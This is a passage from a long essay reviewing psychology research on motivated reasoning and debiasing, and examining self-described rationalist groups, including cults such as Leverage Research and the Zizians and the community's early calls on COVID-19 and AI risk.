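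Pronin's (2006) review reports that people still claim objectivity after learning how common such biases are. In their first experiment, Mandel and colleagues told participants that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves better than average. They then asked participants how the most accurate measures available would rate them. In response, 58% expected the same rating they had given themselves, 19% a worse one and 22% a better one. Many of the 58% may have been correct, but the warning did not lead them to expect a different rating.

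### Feeling objective

A person who believes she is objective may act on her opinions more readily. Uhlmann and Cohen (2007), in *I think it, therefore it's true*, argue that feeling objective makes people treat their beliefs as valid because they hold them. On this account, feeling objective makes a person freer to act on a prejudice she already has, rather than creating a new one.

Uhlmann and Cohen tested whether feeling objective affects hiring decisions. Before some participants judged applicants, the researchers used a technique called priming to try to make them feel objective. These participants discriminated more by gender. The effect was strongest among people who endorsed stereotypes about men and women, and among those whom the researchers had subtly reminded of such stereotypes.

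If the result is right, it should worry people who remind themselves that they are rational before making a decision, but later work gives it uneven support. In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014) had people assess a younger or an older applicant for a job that suited stereotypes about the young. Either before or after the assessment, participants filled in a questionnaire that prompted them to see themselves as objective or one that prompted them to see themselves as biased. People who filled in either questionnaire first discriminated more against the older applicant. Uhlmann and Cohen's account doesn't easily explain why both questionnaires had this effect, but participants tended to deny that they were biased, and denying it may have made them feel objective.

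*Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions*, a Japanese study, repeated Uhlmann and Cohen's second experiment with male students. In the original, men with stereotyped beliefs rated male applicants above female ones after the objectivity step. The Japanese students showed no significant effect. They may hold different stereotypes from the American participants, or the original result may have been due to chance. The evidence consists of one original report, one extension that only partly fits and one failed replication, so the idea remains a plausible guess about the effect of self-confidence.

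### Knowing about a bias and approving of it

Nearly all of this research assumes that people don't want to be biased and so would correct a bias if they saw it. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning depends on this assumption, since it holds that people give up a conclusion when they can't build an honest-looking case for it. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports an exception. Cusimano and Lombrozo count a belief as biased if something unrelated to its accuracy, such as the good that holding it would do, helped to produce it.

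In the first two studies, with 122 and 225 American online participants, people considered factual claims, such as that God exists, that people have free will and that everyone gets what they deserve in the end. They reported whether they believed each claim, how much evidence they had, and how morally good it was to believe it. How morally good they thought a belief was helped predict whether they held it, even after accounting for how much evidence they said they had, which would not happen if they cared only about evidence. People held some beliefs they considered morally good while saying they lacked the evidence for them, and felt justified in doing so.

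In the other studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave people moral reasons to favour one conclusion, for instance that the alternative would be disrespectful to somebody. Participants noticed that morality had influenced their judgment and still rated their reasoning as ideal. They did not think others were more subject to this influence than they were, so the bias blind spot disappeared. They also approved of demanding more proof for a morally risky conclusion than for a safe one. Many people would defend this in ordinary life, for example by wanting stronger evidence than a stranger would before believing that a friend had stolen something.

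Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether people ought to reason this way. But their finding limits what teaching people about bias can achieve, because someone who thinks her bias is a virtue has no reason to remove it. The school programme might be an example. If the woman thinks doubting the programme lets children down, she may know she went easy on the study and feel fine about it.

Moralised rationality could change this, since a person who thinks it wrong to believe without evidence can't comfortably tell herself that loyalty excuses it. She might then act on her principle and check a study whose conclusion she likes, or she might go as easy on it as before, with the only change being that she can no longer admit it. An experimenter could find out which happens more often by running Cusimano and Lombrozo's tasks on people who have filled in the Moralized Rationality Scale.

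### Testing rationalists themselves

The participants in all this research were students, university staff, online workers and members of survey panels. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of bias among people who describe themselves as rationalists, and the results so far don't show whether they are less biased than other people, more biased or no different.

A useful study would have to measure how one-sided each person is rather than how many puzzles she can solve. It could use Hutmacher and colleagues' method, in which everyone reads two invented studies of equal strength with opposite results. A rationalist with no party to defend may look fair about gun bans because she has nothing at stake. The study would therefore also need questions on which the rationalist community has a majority view, such as how dangerous advanced AI is, since agreement on those might have become a sign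 of membership.

The comparison group should again be outsiders who share the members' prior opinions, but here they should also have similar education and reflection scores. In both groups, researchers should separately measure reasoning skill, how much people value rationality, how biased they think they are, and how attached they feel to a group. If rationalists were fairer, these measures would show whether their skill or their values accounted for it. If they were more one-sided, the measures would show whether the bias was concentrated among those most attached to the group.

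Many rationalists have met the standard tests before and would recognise a table about skin cream. A better test would measure what they do unprompted. Researchers could send people a short summary of a study with a link to its full methods, and record who opens the link when they like the conclusion and when they don't. The woman in the sceptics' society would have answered any questionnaire well, but she made her mistake by not opening a link.

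Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that joining caused it, because people who are already fair-minded or combative may be more likely to join. Following newcomers from their first months would help to separate the effect of joining from these earlier differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of the larger effects in Marie and Petersen's surveys, a researcher would need roughly 400 people in each group, which is manageable. Recruiting them would take some care, because a notice on LessWrong inviting people to show how unbiased they are would mostly attract those who expect to do well.

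## Can people learn to check their own beliefs, or do they need critics?

The people in the studies of bias reasoned with whatever habits they already had. Those who were good at puzzles were no fairer to the other side, and neither were those who believed in open-minded thinking. A member of LessWrong could reply that nobody had taught them to check their own beliefs, and that this is a skill people have to learn.

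The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade each other and judge each other's arguments, and that it works badly when one person has to do both. If they are right, someone who wants true beliefs needs critics more than solitary practice.

### Imagining the opposite result

Lord and colleagues credit Francis Bacon with first noticing that people fail to consider possibilities at odds with their beliefs. In their 1984 experiments, imagining the opposite worked better than trying to be fair. Participants in one experiment judged new evidence on social issues, much as in the 1979 study of capital punishment. In the other, they tested an impression of somebody's personality, which people tend to do badly because they ask questions likely to confirm it.

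The researchers got people to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more obvious.

An appeal to fairness probably does less because a person who is trying to be fair checks whether she feels fair, and she usually does. Asking about the opposite result gives her something to do instead. The woman in the sceptics' society could have tried it on the school study in four steps:

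1. Write the result in one sentence, such as "Children in the programme were happier."
2. Reverse the result and change nothing else. The study still has sixty children who scored their own happiness, and a quarter of them are still missing at the end, but now the programme has made them unhappier.
3. Write down what she would say about that study. She would probably object that sixty children are too few, that their own ratings are unreliable, and that the missing quarter could have changed the answer.
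4. Apply the same objections to the real study. They all still hold, because the method is the same.

For an opinion that doesn't rest on a single study, a similar exercise is to list reasons why it might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure were less influenced by it. The list should probably be short. *Giving Debiasing Away* (Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, 2009) describes research in which people who tried to think of many other ways an event could have turned out became more certain that the actual outcome had been inevitable, perhaps because they found the task hard and concluded that there weren't many alternatives. Nobody knew then whether the same would happen to people questioning their opinions, but listing two strong objections seems safer than listing ten weak ones.

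The exercise makes a person treat two results alike, but it doesn't tell her how strict to be. Someone who would accept a sixty-person study whatever it found will pass the exercise. Most later researchers have trained people on neutral problems, whereas Lord and colleagues tested the exercise on social issues, which people care about. But they prompted their participants at the moment of judgment, and nobody prompted the woman when her friend's message arrived.

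### Why the habit may not transfer

For training to work, people would have to learn to prompt themselves. Lilienfeld and colleagues hoped this was possible, because they thought one-sided thinking contributed to political and religious extremism. But psychologists had put far more effort into listing biases than into correcting them. A 2008 search of the research literature returned 1,211 references to cognitive bias and only 158 to reducing it.

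Their main reason for doubt was that people who learn to think critically about one subject often fail to do so about another. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, firmly believed in large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, despite overwhelming evidence against it. The physicist Arthur Schawlow, also a Nobel laureate, was convinced that facilitated communication, a discredited technique for autistic people, worked.

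Other obstacles involve motivation. People who see bias only in others won't think they need training, and some who admit to bias won't believe it harms them. Learning about errors in reasoning may not help a person who hates her opponents. Psychologists also disagreed about whether simply teaching people about biases helps. Hal Arkes had called this "absolutely worthless" on its own, while Daniel Willingham thought training could help modestly if it gave people specific rules, such as a reminder to consider other points of view.

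Researchers have since shown that the effects of training can last. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported on videos that taught people about six biases, including the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing view. Two months later, the average trained person still did better than about 84% of untrained people, an effect of more than one standard deviation. Successful training usually has an effect of about half a standard deviation, and researchers rarely check after more than a few weeks.

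Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether such training works when nobody mentions bias. They gave 290 graduate students a single training session, either before or after the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know the case was a test. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their initial hypothesis. This is good evidence against Lilienfeld and colleagues' worry about transfer. But the students had no loyalty to anyone in the case, and being wrong would not have embarrassed them in front of their friends.

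### A term of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a much longer course of training. They compared 113 students in critical thinking classes at an American state university with 284 students in other introductory philosophy classes. The critical thinking classes taught five rules:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
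- Remember that an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean).
- Ignore money and time that you can't get back (sunk costs).
- Compare an option with its alternatives before accepting or rejecting it (opportunity costs).
- Don't expect a run of heads to make tails more likely (the gambler's fallacy).

The teacher introduced each rule with a case that hardly anyone gets wrong. For example, someone who is allowed to keep one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and keeps it without looking in the others. The students saw the mistake, worked out the rule and committed themselves to it, often in front of the class. For the rest of the term they worked through harder cases, mixed together. When a student forgot a rule, the teacher would ask something like "Isn't this like the 3 envelope problem?"

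Bishop and colleagues think most students already had the rules but didn't notice when the rules applied. Someone may see at once that eating chocolate the day before getting a spot doesn't prove that chocolate causes acne, and still settle an argument about capital punishment based on ideology.

At the start and end of term, all the students read short arguments that broke the rules. In one, crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law. The students rated how much reason this gave to conclude that the law had worked, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong), so lower ratings were better. Sixteen months later, 94 of the students, including 28 from the critical thinking classes, answered new questions on the same rules.

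| Error | Trained students, start and end of term | Other students, start and end of term | Effect at end of term (standard deviations) | Sixteen months later, trained and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | 4.3 → 2.7 | 4.5 → 4.7 | 0.91 | 3.4 and 5.0 |
| Ignoring regression | 4.5 → 2.0 | 4.7 → 5.0 | 1.42 | 3.2 and 4.3 |
| Counting sunk costs | 5.4 → 1.4 | 5.5 → 5.6 | 2.01 | 1.9 and 4.2 |
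| Overlooking alternatives | 5.4 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 5.7 | 1.35 | 2.3 and 5.0 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.2 → 2.2 | 2.3 → 2.7 | 0.18 (not reliable) | 1.9 and 2.5 |

Four of the five errors shrank a great deal, and the trained students were still clearly ahead after sixteen months. The fifth, the gambler's fallacy, did not shrink, probably because the question was so easy that both groups rejected the argument from the start. The trained students' ratings of two good arguments barely changed, so they had not just become suspicious of everything.

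There are several reasons to expect smaller effects elsewhere. The students chose their classes, one of the researchers taught the critical thinking classes, and only a quarter of the trained students took the last test. That test also looked just like the earlier ones, which may have reminded them of the rules. Still, the trained and untrained students started out alike, and Bishop and colleagues had found the same pattern nineteen weeks after an earlier course.

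The questions were about an invented water policy, a swimming coach and a war between two imaginary countries, and none involved a belief the students cared about. The students learned to recognise a familiar mistake in an unfamiliar subject, which is what Lilienfeld and colleagues feared people couldn't do. The woman in the sceptics' society has a different problem, because she recognised the faults of a small study about prayer but missed the same faults in one about schools. To know whether a term of practice would help her, we would have to repeat the test with some conclusions the students liked and others they disliked.

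The classes also don't show that people can learn to check their own beliefs without critics, because critics were part of the training. Other students quickly persuaded anyone who got an easy case wrong, and for months a teacher pointed out each failure to apply a rule. The students may still have learned to do without this help.

### A year after a rationality workshop

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has tried hardest to teach rationalists to reason better. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) surveyed people about a week before one of its four-day workshops and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second.

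They reported that they planned their projects more effectively (an improvement of 0.45 standard deviations), found their emotions more of a help than a hindrance (0.41), were more satisfied with their work (0.36) and felt less stuck in life (0.31). They also reported being slightly happier and more conscientious. Their incomes and working hours did not change.

Keys found no sign that workshop participants had become less biased, but the survey was a poor test of this. To stop people recognising the questions, Keys gave each one to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, which left the groups small. On three of the four measures (overconfidence, anchoring and the effect of a question's wording), participants showed no reliable bias even before the workshop. The fourth measure was a logic puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George.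 Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

After the workshop, survey participants were no more likely to say that a friend had told them in the past week about a trait or behaviour they could improve. The share who had discussed with someone whether a bias was affecting them rose from 56% to 64%, but the rise was not statistically reliable.

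Keys did not use a randomised control group, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year, so we can't tell how much the participants would have improved anyway. People may sign up when they feel stuck, and most people who feel stuck eventually feel better. Keys looked for signs of this and found few. Participants who answered after fifteen months had improved no more than those who answered after six, which suggests that they weren't simply improving with time. Following up with people who hadn't replied made little difference to the results.

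A control group would not have solved the problem of relying on people's descriptions of themselves. The workshop taught participants that it is good to plan for obstacles, so afterwards they had more reason to say that they did. Keys points this out, and had begun asking two friends of each participant for their impressions as well.

Keys says the survey did not focus on whether participants judged evidence more accurately, and nobody asked them to weigh evidence against something they believed. The results are a fair reason to think the workshops make people more effective, but they don't show whether people become fairer to views they dislike.

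### A tool for persuading other people

People are poor at finding faults in their own reasons, which is odd if reasoning exists to improve the beliefs of the person doing it, as psychologists usually assume. Mercier and Sperber explain this weakness by what each side of a conversation stands to gain.

Suppose a man wants his friend to come to a particular restaurant. He gains nothing by thinking of reasons against it, and little by preparing a perfect case, since he would spend time answering objections she might never raise. It is easier to say that the food is good and see how she responds. If she objects that it is expensive, he can mention the cheap lunch menu. The theory therefore predicts that people will mostly think of reasons for their own side and will not examine those reasons closely before using them.

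His friend, by contrast, needs to tell strong reasons from weak ones, because people will mislead her if she accepts every argument and she will miss good advice if she accepts none. When two people who disagree argue like this, each builds one side of the case and tests the other, and together they may do better than either would alone.

This system works poorly when someone reasons alone. She comes up with a reason for something she already believes, so nothing prompts her to examine that reason closely. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, apply this to scientists, whom psychologists have often pictured as improving their beliefs alone. They argue that scientists check their own reasons only cursorily, as everyone does, but are good at evaluating their colleagues' reasons.

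It is hard to test what reasoning evolved for, but easier to test whether people judge others' arguments well. A commentary printed with Mercier and Sperber's article objected that some of the evidence for this ability was circular. In the persuasion experiments they relied on, researchers had called arguments strong or weak according to how well those arguments had persuaded people in earlier tests, so it was no surprise that people found the strong ones more persuasive. To avoid this circularity, researchers need problems whose right answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

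### Rejecting one's own argument

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used logic problems in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. In a typical problem, a shop might sell apples and other fruit, none of the apples might be organic, and participants would have to decide what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of it is not organic, though the rest might be. In the first experiment, 237 American online workers chose answers to five problems and explained each choice.

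They then saw each problem again with their own answer and another participant's answer and explanation, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers had swapped the two answers. A participant who had answered wrongly saw the right answer presented as her own. Her wrong answer, with the explanation she had written a few minutes earlier, was presented as someone else's.

About half the participants later said they had noticed a switch, and the researchers left them out. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. People rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

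The researchers ran a second experiment, with 174 people, to check that people don't simply do better when they see a problem again. Participants gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Few did, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). They told good arguments from bad only when they mistook their own for someone else's, rejecting 69% of their arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

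This striking result comes from the less attentive half of the sample. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had solved the problem noticed the switch, compared with 41% of those who hadn't. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the research, raises the possibility that some participants were paying little attention to the problems or their own answers. Participants earned seventy cents for about ten minutes' work. Rationalists like to think they are careful reasoners, and careful reasoners might show a smaller difference. Participants were also imperfect critics, rejecting more than two in five of the sound arguments.

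Trouche and colleagues changed both whose argument participants thought they were reading and what participants thought they believed, so the result may not depend only on whose argument it was. People who read that they had chosen one answer were looking at an argument for a different one, so they disagreed with it. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement is what makes people careful. In earlier research by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted most arguments whose conclusions they agreed with, and rejected the invalid ones not much more often than the valid ones. So a person will probably accept a stranger's bad argument if she agrees with its conclusion, just as the woman in the sceptics' society accepted the school study, which she had not written.

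This may also explain why considering the opposite works. When a person imagines that the school study found the programme harmful, she briefly disagrees with its conclusion, and so reads its methods as an opponent would. Asking her to be fair does not have this effect, because she still agrees with the conclusion.

### Four cards and a group

The best-known evidence that discussion improves reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

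Most people choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because an odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows even numbers behind consonants too. People who pick the 4 are looking for a card that fits the rule instead of one that could break it.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to college students in 1998. Only about one in ten solved it alone, but about three-quarters of groups of five or six did. At the individual rate, a group of five has about a 41% chance of including someone who could solve it alone (1 − 0.9⁵), and a group of six about 47%. Some groups without such a member must therefore have reached the answer by arguing, with one member ruling out the 4 and another noticing the 7. Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier later found that arguments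 explain such groups' success better than their members' confidence does.

The card task suits discussion unusually well, because anyone who hears the right answer explained can see that it is right, and nobody has spent years defending a wrong one. Arguments about school programmes or the danger of advanced AI can rarely be settled by a simple demonstration. Discussion should still expose bad reasons on such questions, but we can't expect it to lead people to the truth as often.

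### Critics who disagree

Members of a group that prizes reasoning may argue constantly, but whether this helps them check a belief depends on whether they disagree about it. Suppose a paper contains a flaw that a reader who dislikes its conclusion has a 40% chance of noticing, and a reader who likes it has a 5% chance. If five people who like the conclusion read the paper, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Ten such readers would be needed to match one opponent, even if each noticed flaws independently. Friends who have read the same essays will tend to miss the same flaws, so the real number of readers needed would be higher.

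The figures are invented, but they show how a large, clever group could end up like Agassi's medieval scholastics, who criticised one another well but did not question the beliefs they shared. Because the group handles disagreements well, its members may come to trust its judgment even on beliefs that none of them has ever challenged.

A group can ask one of its members to argue the other side. Zenker (2018) lists the "devil's advocate" among techniques for reducing bias in legal decisions, meaning a reminder that the opposite view might be right. But if disagreement makes people look hard, someone who only pretends to disagree may stop looking once they have enough objections to play the part. Courts don't depend on pretence alone, as Zenker also lists review by higher courts, which can overturn decisions.

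Some rationalists do teach people to work with someone who really disagrees. *retrospective on teaching rationality workshops* describes a method based partly on a CFAR class called Double Crux. Each person restates the other's position until the other accepts it as fair. Then each looks for a crux, an underlying belief that would change their mind about the whole dispute if it proved false. If the woman's belief in the school programme depended on the children being happier a year later, she and an opponent could stop arguing about education and look for a study that had measured their happiness.

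The source of a criticism seems to matter less than people might fear. In an experiment reported by Mercier and Sperber (2019), people judged equally strong arguments much the same whether they came from someone they trusted highly or someone they distrusted highly. But Mercier and Sperber expect people to put less effort into understanding someone they don't respect. A rationalist who thinks of critics as "sneerers" may therefore never weigh what they say.

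When no opponent is available, practical tasks can sometimes test a person's reasoning instead. Someone repairing a machine finds out whether her reasoning was right, however much she liked it. In September 2025, when CFAR announced that it would run workshops again, it listed as an unsolved problem that participants experiment with new ways of thinking but get too few checks on whether these work. The announcement contrasted them with people at the Burning Man festival, who also experiment on themselves but have to repair complicated electronics in the desert without spare parts. CFAR also asked readers, ten years after Keys's survey, what data it should collect to find out how participants were doing.

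Many of the beliefs people defend most firmly, about religion, politics or the distant future, will not be tested this way for years, if ever. On those questions people have to depend on opponents to find their mistakes, and a group that cuts itself off from outsiders, as a few rationalist groups have done, loses that check.

The woman in the sceptics' society forwarded the school study to people who shared her hopes for the programme. She would have learned more by sending it to a parent who had campaigned against the programme, who would probably have noticed the missing quarter of the children within minutes. He might also have raised some bad objections, since opponents reject sound arguments as well as unsound ones, but she could have checked the number of missing children in the study herself.

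## The record of self-described rationalist groups

A few groups within the rationalist community cut themselves off from outsiders, and some of them ended badly. Other members of the community stocked up for a pandemic before most people around them had changed their plans. Critics and admirers cite different cases. A case can show that something is possible and, if someone looked closely, how it came about, but not how often it happens or whether the same people would have fared better if they had never cared about reason.

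### A promise and a warning

The community began among people interested in the far future of technology. According to Futures Garden's critical primer *Rationalists* (2026), Yudkowsky started a mailing list called SL4 in 2001 to discuss machines much more intelligent than humans. In late 2006 he began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and over the next few years he wrote hundreds of essays on how to think, which readers call the Sequences. LessWrong opened in 2009 to carry on the discussion. Members then started meeting in person, sharing houses and founding organisations such as CFAR.

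Futures Garden contrasts these rationalists, who treat human reason as "broken firmware in need of patching", with Enlightenment thinkers, who trusted it. Someone who thinks that everyone's mind is broken and that she has found the patch may end up with a low opinion of everyone else, even though the idea of reason as broken sounds modest.

Some readers did take the Sequences this way. According to Ozy Brennan's article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025), they hoped that Yudkowsky had worked out an art of thinking better, and that learning it would make them brilliant, successful and happy and bring them into a small elite shaping the future of humanity. Brennan, a rationalist, says this isn't true. Newcomers found a community of ordinary people who knew some statistics and some techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy.

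Yudkowsky had seen part of the danger by December 2007, when he argued in *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. Calling the goal "rationality", he argued, would not prevent this. The same month he wrote about the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who prized reason above everything but ended up treating her judgement as final.

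The warning was in the community's founding texts more than a year before LessWrong opened, but several groups still went wrong. It may have kept others out of trouble, but cults that never formed would go unreported. Yudkowsky seems to have followed his own advice. According to Brennan, he has stayed out of most community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

### Three groups that went wrong

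Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups in or near the community, and others who remembered its early years. They included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. People who distrust outsiders spoke freely to someone they knew. But Brennan shares many of their assumptions and has to go on living among them, so an outsider might have asked harder questions about the community as a whole.

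Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups that came to hold very strange beliefs. Some did no harm beyond that, but Black Lotus, Leverage Research and the Zizians did. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members built a theory of the world partly out of a role-playing game, *Mage: The Ascension*. Leverage Research was an independent research organisation whose staff lived together and studied psychology, among much else. The Zizians are a loose set of vegan anarchists. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, whom some describe as their leader, but they don't use the name or consider themselves a group.

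Authorities have linked the Zizians to six violent deaths, three in 2022 and three in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), one member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was later killed. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at home in Pennsylvania. A US Border Patrol agent and a third member died in a shootout in Vermont. *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report published by WHYY in early 2026, counted seven members in jail in three states, all awaiting trial.

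In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents (Alan Keays, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont*, 2026). She had denied killing them in a letter to the media the year before. Teresa Youngblut, whom federal prosecutors accuse of killing the border agent, David Maland, could face the death penalty. Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official version of the shooting (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). That case had moved so slowly that in September the judge decided to supervise the exchange of evidence herself (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). It is for the courts to decide who was responsible for the deaths in these cases.

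### Ideas or excuses?

Scholars who study abusive groups often treat the beliefs as secondary. In their view, the control comes from threats, lack of sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader, and the doctrine is a rationalisation. Most of Brennan's interviewees stressed that their groups were different. They said that isolation made things worse, but that the main cause was that people sincerely believed certain ideas and acted on them.

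According to Brennan, the Zizians held an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose, under which they should always escalate when threatened. In theory, this deters threats. Suppose a bully gains 10 if his victim gives in and loses 50 if the victim fights. Threatening is worthwhile only if he thinks the probability *p* that the victim will give in is more than 5/6 (10*p* > 50(1 − *p*)). Bullies who know that someone always fights will therefore rarely threaten that person. But the policy can't deter people who haven't heard of it, or whose job gives them no choice about whether to back down, and with them it only leads to a fight.

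The strongest evidence for Brennan's reading is that the Zizians had argued for this theory for years before any violence. Also, not everyone involved lived under someone's control. The man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading a blog. Still, Brennan admits to speculating, because the Zizians have no former members to interview and tend to drop their old friends.

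The interviewees' explanation may also be a rationalisation, though a sincere one. Rationalists admire people who follow an argument wherever it goes, so someone looking back on a bad year may find it more bearable to say that she followed a mistaken argument than that she was lonely, exhausted and afraid of being thrown out. If she published the theory years before the act, she did not invent it afterwards, but she may still have used it as a justification when she was angry. It would help to know how many people accepted the same theory and never hurt anyone.

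The Leverage case is easier to follow because former members have described it. Researchers there had a theory of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and a technique called belief reporting, in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then stated what she "really" believed. A person who heard herself say that she didn't love her partner might end the relationship, even if she had only been irritated that afternoon. The method was meant to expose self-deception, but users could check its results only by using it again.

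Some researchers at Leverage later came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals that nobody consciously notices. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many became convinced that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious, and even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries came to involve working around other people's demons. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

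Members of Black Lotus learned to find a hidden selfish motive behind every choice an outsider made. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of objection, which works equally well against anything. One interviewee thought this outlook was the worst thing about the camp, and took a long time to trust people again afterwards.

### Believing too easily

Psychologists who study motivated reasoning mostly look at people who cling to their existing beliefs. Members of these groups instead gave up beliefs that nearly everyone holds, such as that demons don't exist, because someone offered them an interesting argument.

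Brennan connects this with habits that rationalists count as virtues. Taking an idea seriously means working out everything it implies and acting on it. Agency means pursuing a goal even when that requires doing something odd or breaking a rule. A mistake about decision theory that would only lead a philosopher to publish a bad paper can ruin the life of someone who lives by the theory. Brennan therefore advises people to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it gets, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is permissible. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

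Members of these groups also relied on other people's reasoning. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists often distrust mainstream experts as well as religion and conclude that they should work things out for themselves. Some can't, she said, and look for someone who seems to have thought about it more. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said. A patient who trusts her doctor is also relying on professional exams, journals and other doctors, who would probably notice if he were badly wrong, but someone who trusts a clever friend's theory of the mind has none of these checks.

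Once people had adopted the new beliefs, familiar biases could set in. Leverage members got their work, food, housing, therapy, friends and partners from the organisation, so anyone who doubted its theories stood to lose all of these at once. This is the incentive Kahan describes, and it is far stronger than the awkwardness of disagreeing at a sceptics' society. Leverage's research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the sensible groups couldn't correct the others.

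Brennan noticed that some rationalist groups did much better than others. People from the troubled groups described ordinary days of endless discussion about one another's psychology. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether taking the last chip showed that someone meant to let down their comrades. People from Benton House, the community's first shared house, recalled learning to drive, finding programming jobs and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Even within Leverage, the researchers who were launching a cryptocurrency did better than those who spent their days on psychological "debugging".

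An outside task, such as repairing a machine, tests people's reasoning in a way that a theory about a friend's hidden motives is never tested. It may also be that people who are coping well choose practical work, while people in distress are drawn to long conversations about their feelings. In that case, the work would seem to help people who were already doing well. Brennan describes one resident of Benton House, Mike Blume, who arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, believed wholeheartedly in the cause, and left with skills and a steadier life. His story shows that a vulnerable newcomer can thrive in such a house, but not how many do.

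CFAR seems to be a partial exception. Its staff spent years developing techniques for changing how people think. They mostly tried each one on outside volunteers for about an hour, and dropped it if participants didn't seem happier or better off. This is a weak test of whether a technique helps people find the truth, since a comforting falsehood could pass it. But it did let people outside the group influence which techniques were kept.

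### Two successes and their dates

Brennan also repeats the successes rationalists most often claim, which are being right early about COVID-19 and being among the first to warn about advanced AI. People tend to remember their predictions as better than they were, so these claims are best checked against what rationalists published at the time.

On 28 February 2020 the blogger Jacob Falkovich posted *Seeing the Smoke* on LessWrong, urging readers to prepare for Covid-19. He compared the public to people in a psychology experiment who stayed in a room filling with smoke because nobody else had got up. In a blog post on 23 March, Scott Alexander reviewed the research on face masks and judged that they probably helped. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, didn't recommend masks to the general public until 3 April.

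Alexander was therefore eleven days ahead of official advice. Falkovich was ahead of most of his neighbours, but not of the specialists. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January, and on 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the same US agency, had told Americans to expect the virus to spread and severely disrupt their lives. Anyone who had listened to her already had the main facts. Falkovich added encouragement to act on them without waiting for everyone else, which had some value. Acting without waiting for others was also the habit that did so much damage at Leverage, but in this case the evidence was good.

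Alexander didn't think that he or his friends had predicted the pandemic. In April 2020 he pointed out that forecasters with excellent records had, in February, given only a 3% chance to a case count that the world passed within a month. In his view, the people who handled it well had treated a modest chance of disaster as enough reason to prepare.

Even a clear success wouldn't show that rationalists are better than others at spotting dangers. People who distrust official reassurance will be early when officials are too calm and raise false alarms when officials are right. To judge rationalists' record, we would need a list of every alarm LessWrong members raised, including the forgotten ones.

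In 2008, when very few people took the subject seriously, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a chapter for an academic book on global catastrophes that an advanced AI could be extremely dangerous even if nobody meant it to be. He and other rationalists correctly predicted, long before most experts did, that AI would become powerful enough to worry governments. It is still unclear whether AI will prove as deadly as many of them fear.

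Rationalists were less accurate about how AI would develop than about its danger. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world within hours or weeks rather than years. So far, AI has improved over years, at several companies close behind one another. He could still be right about a later stage. But when someone is right about the danger and wrong about how AI would develop, the correct prediction may have come from good judgement or from luck, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

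### Keeping score

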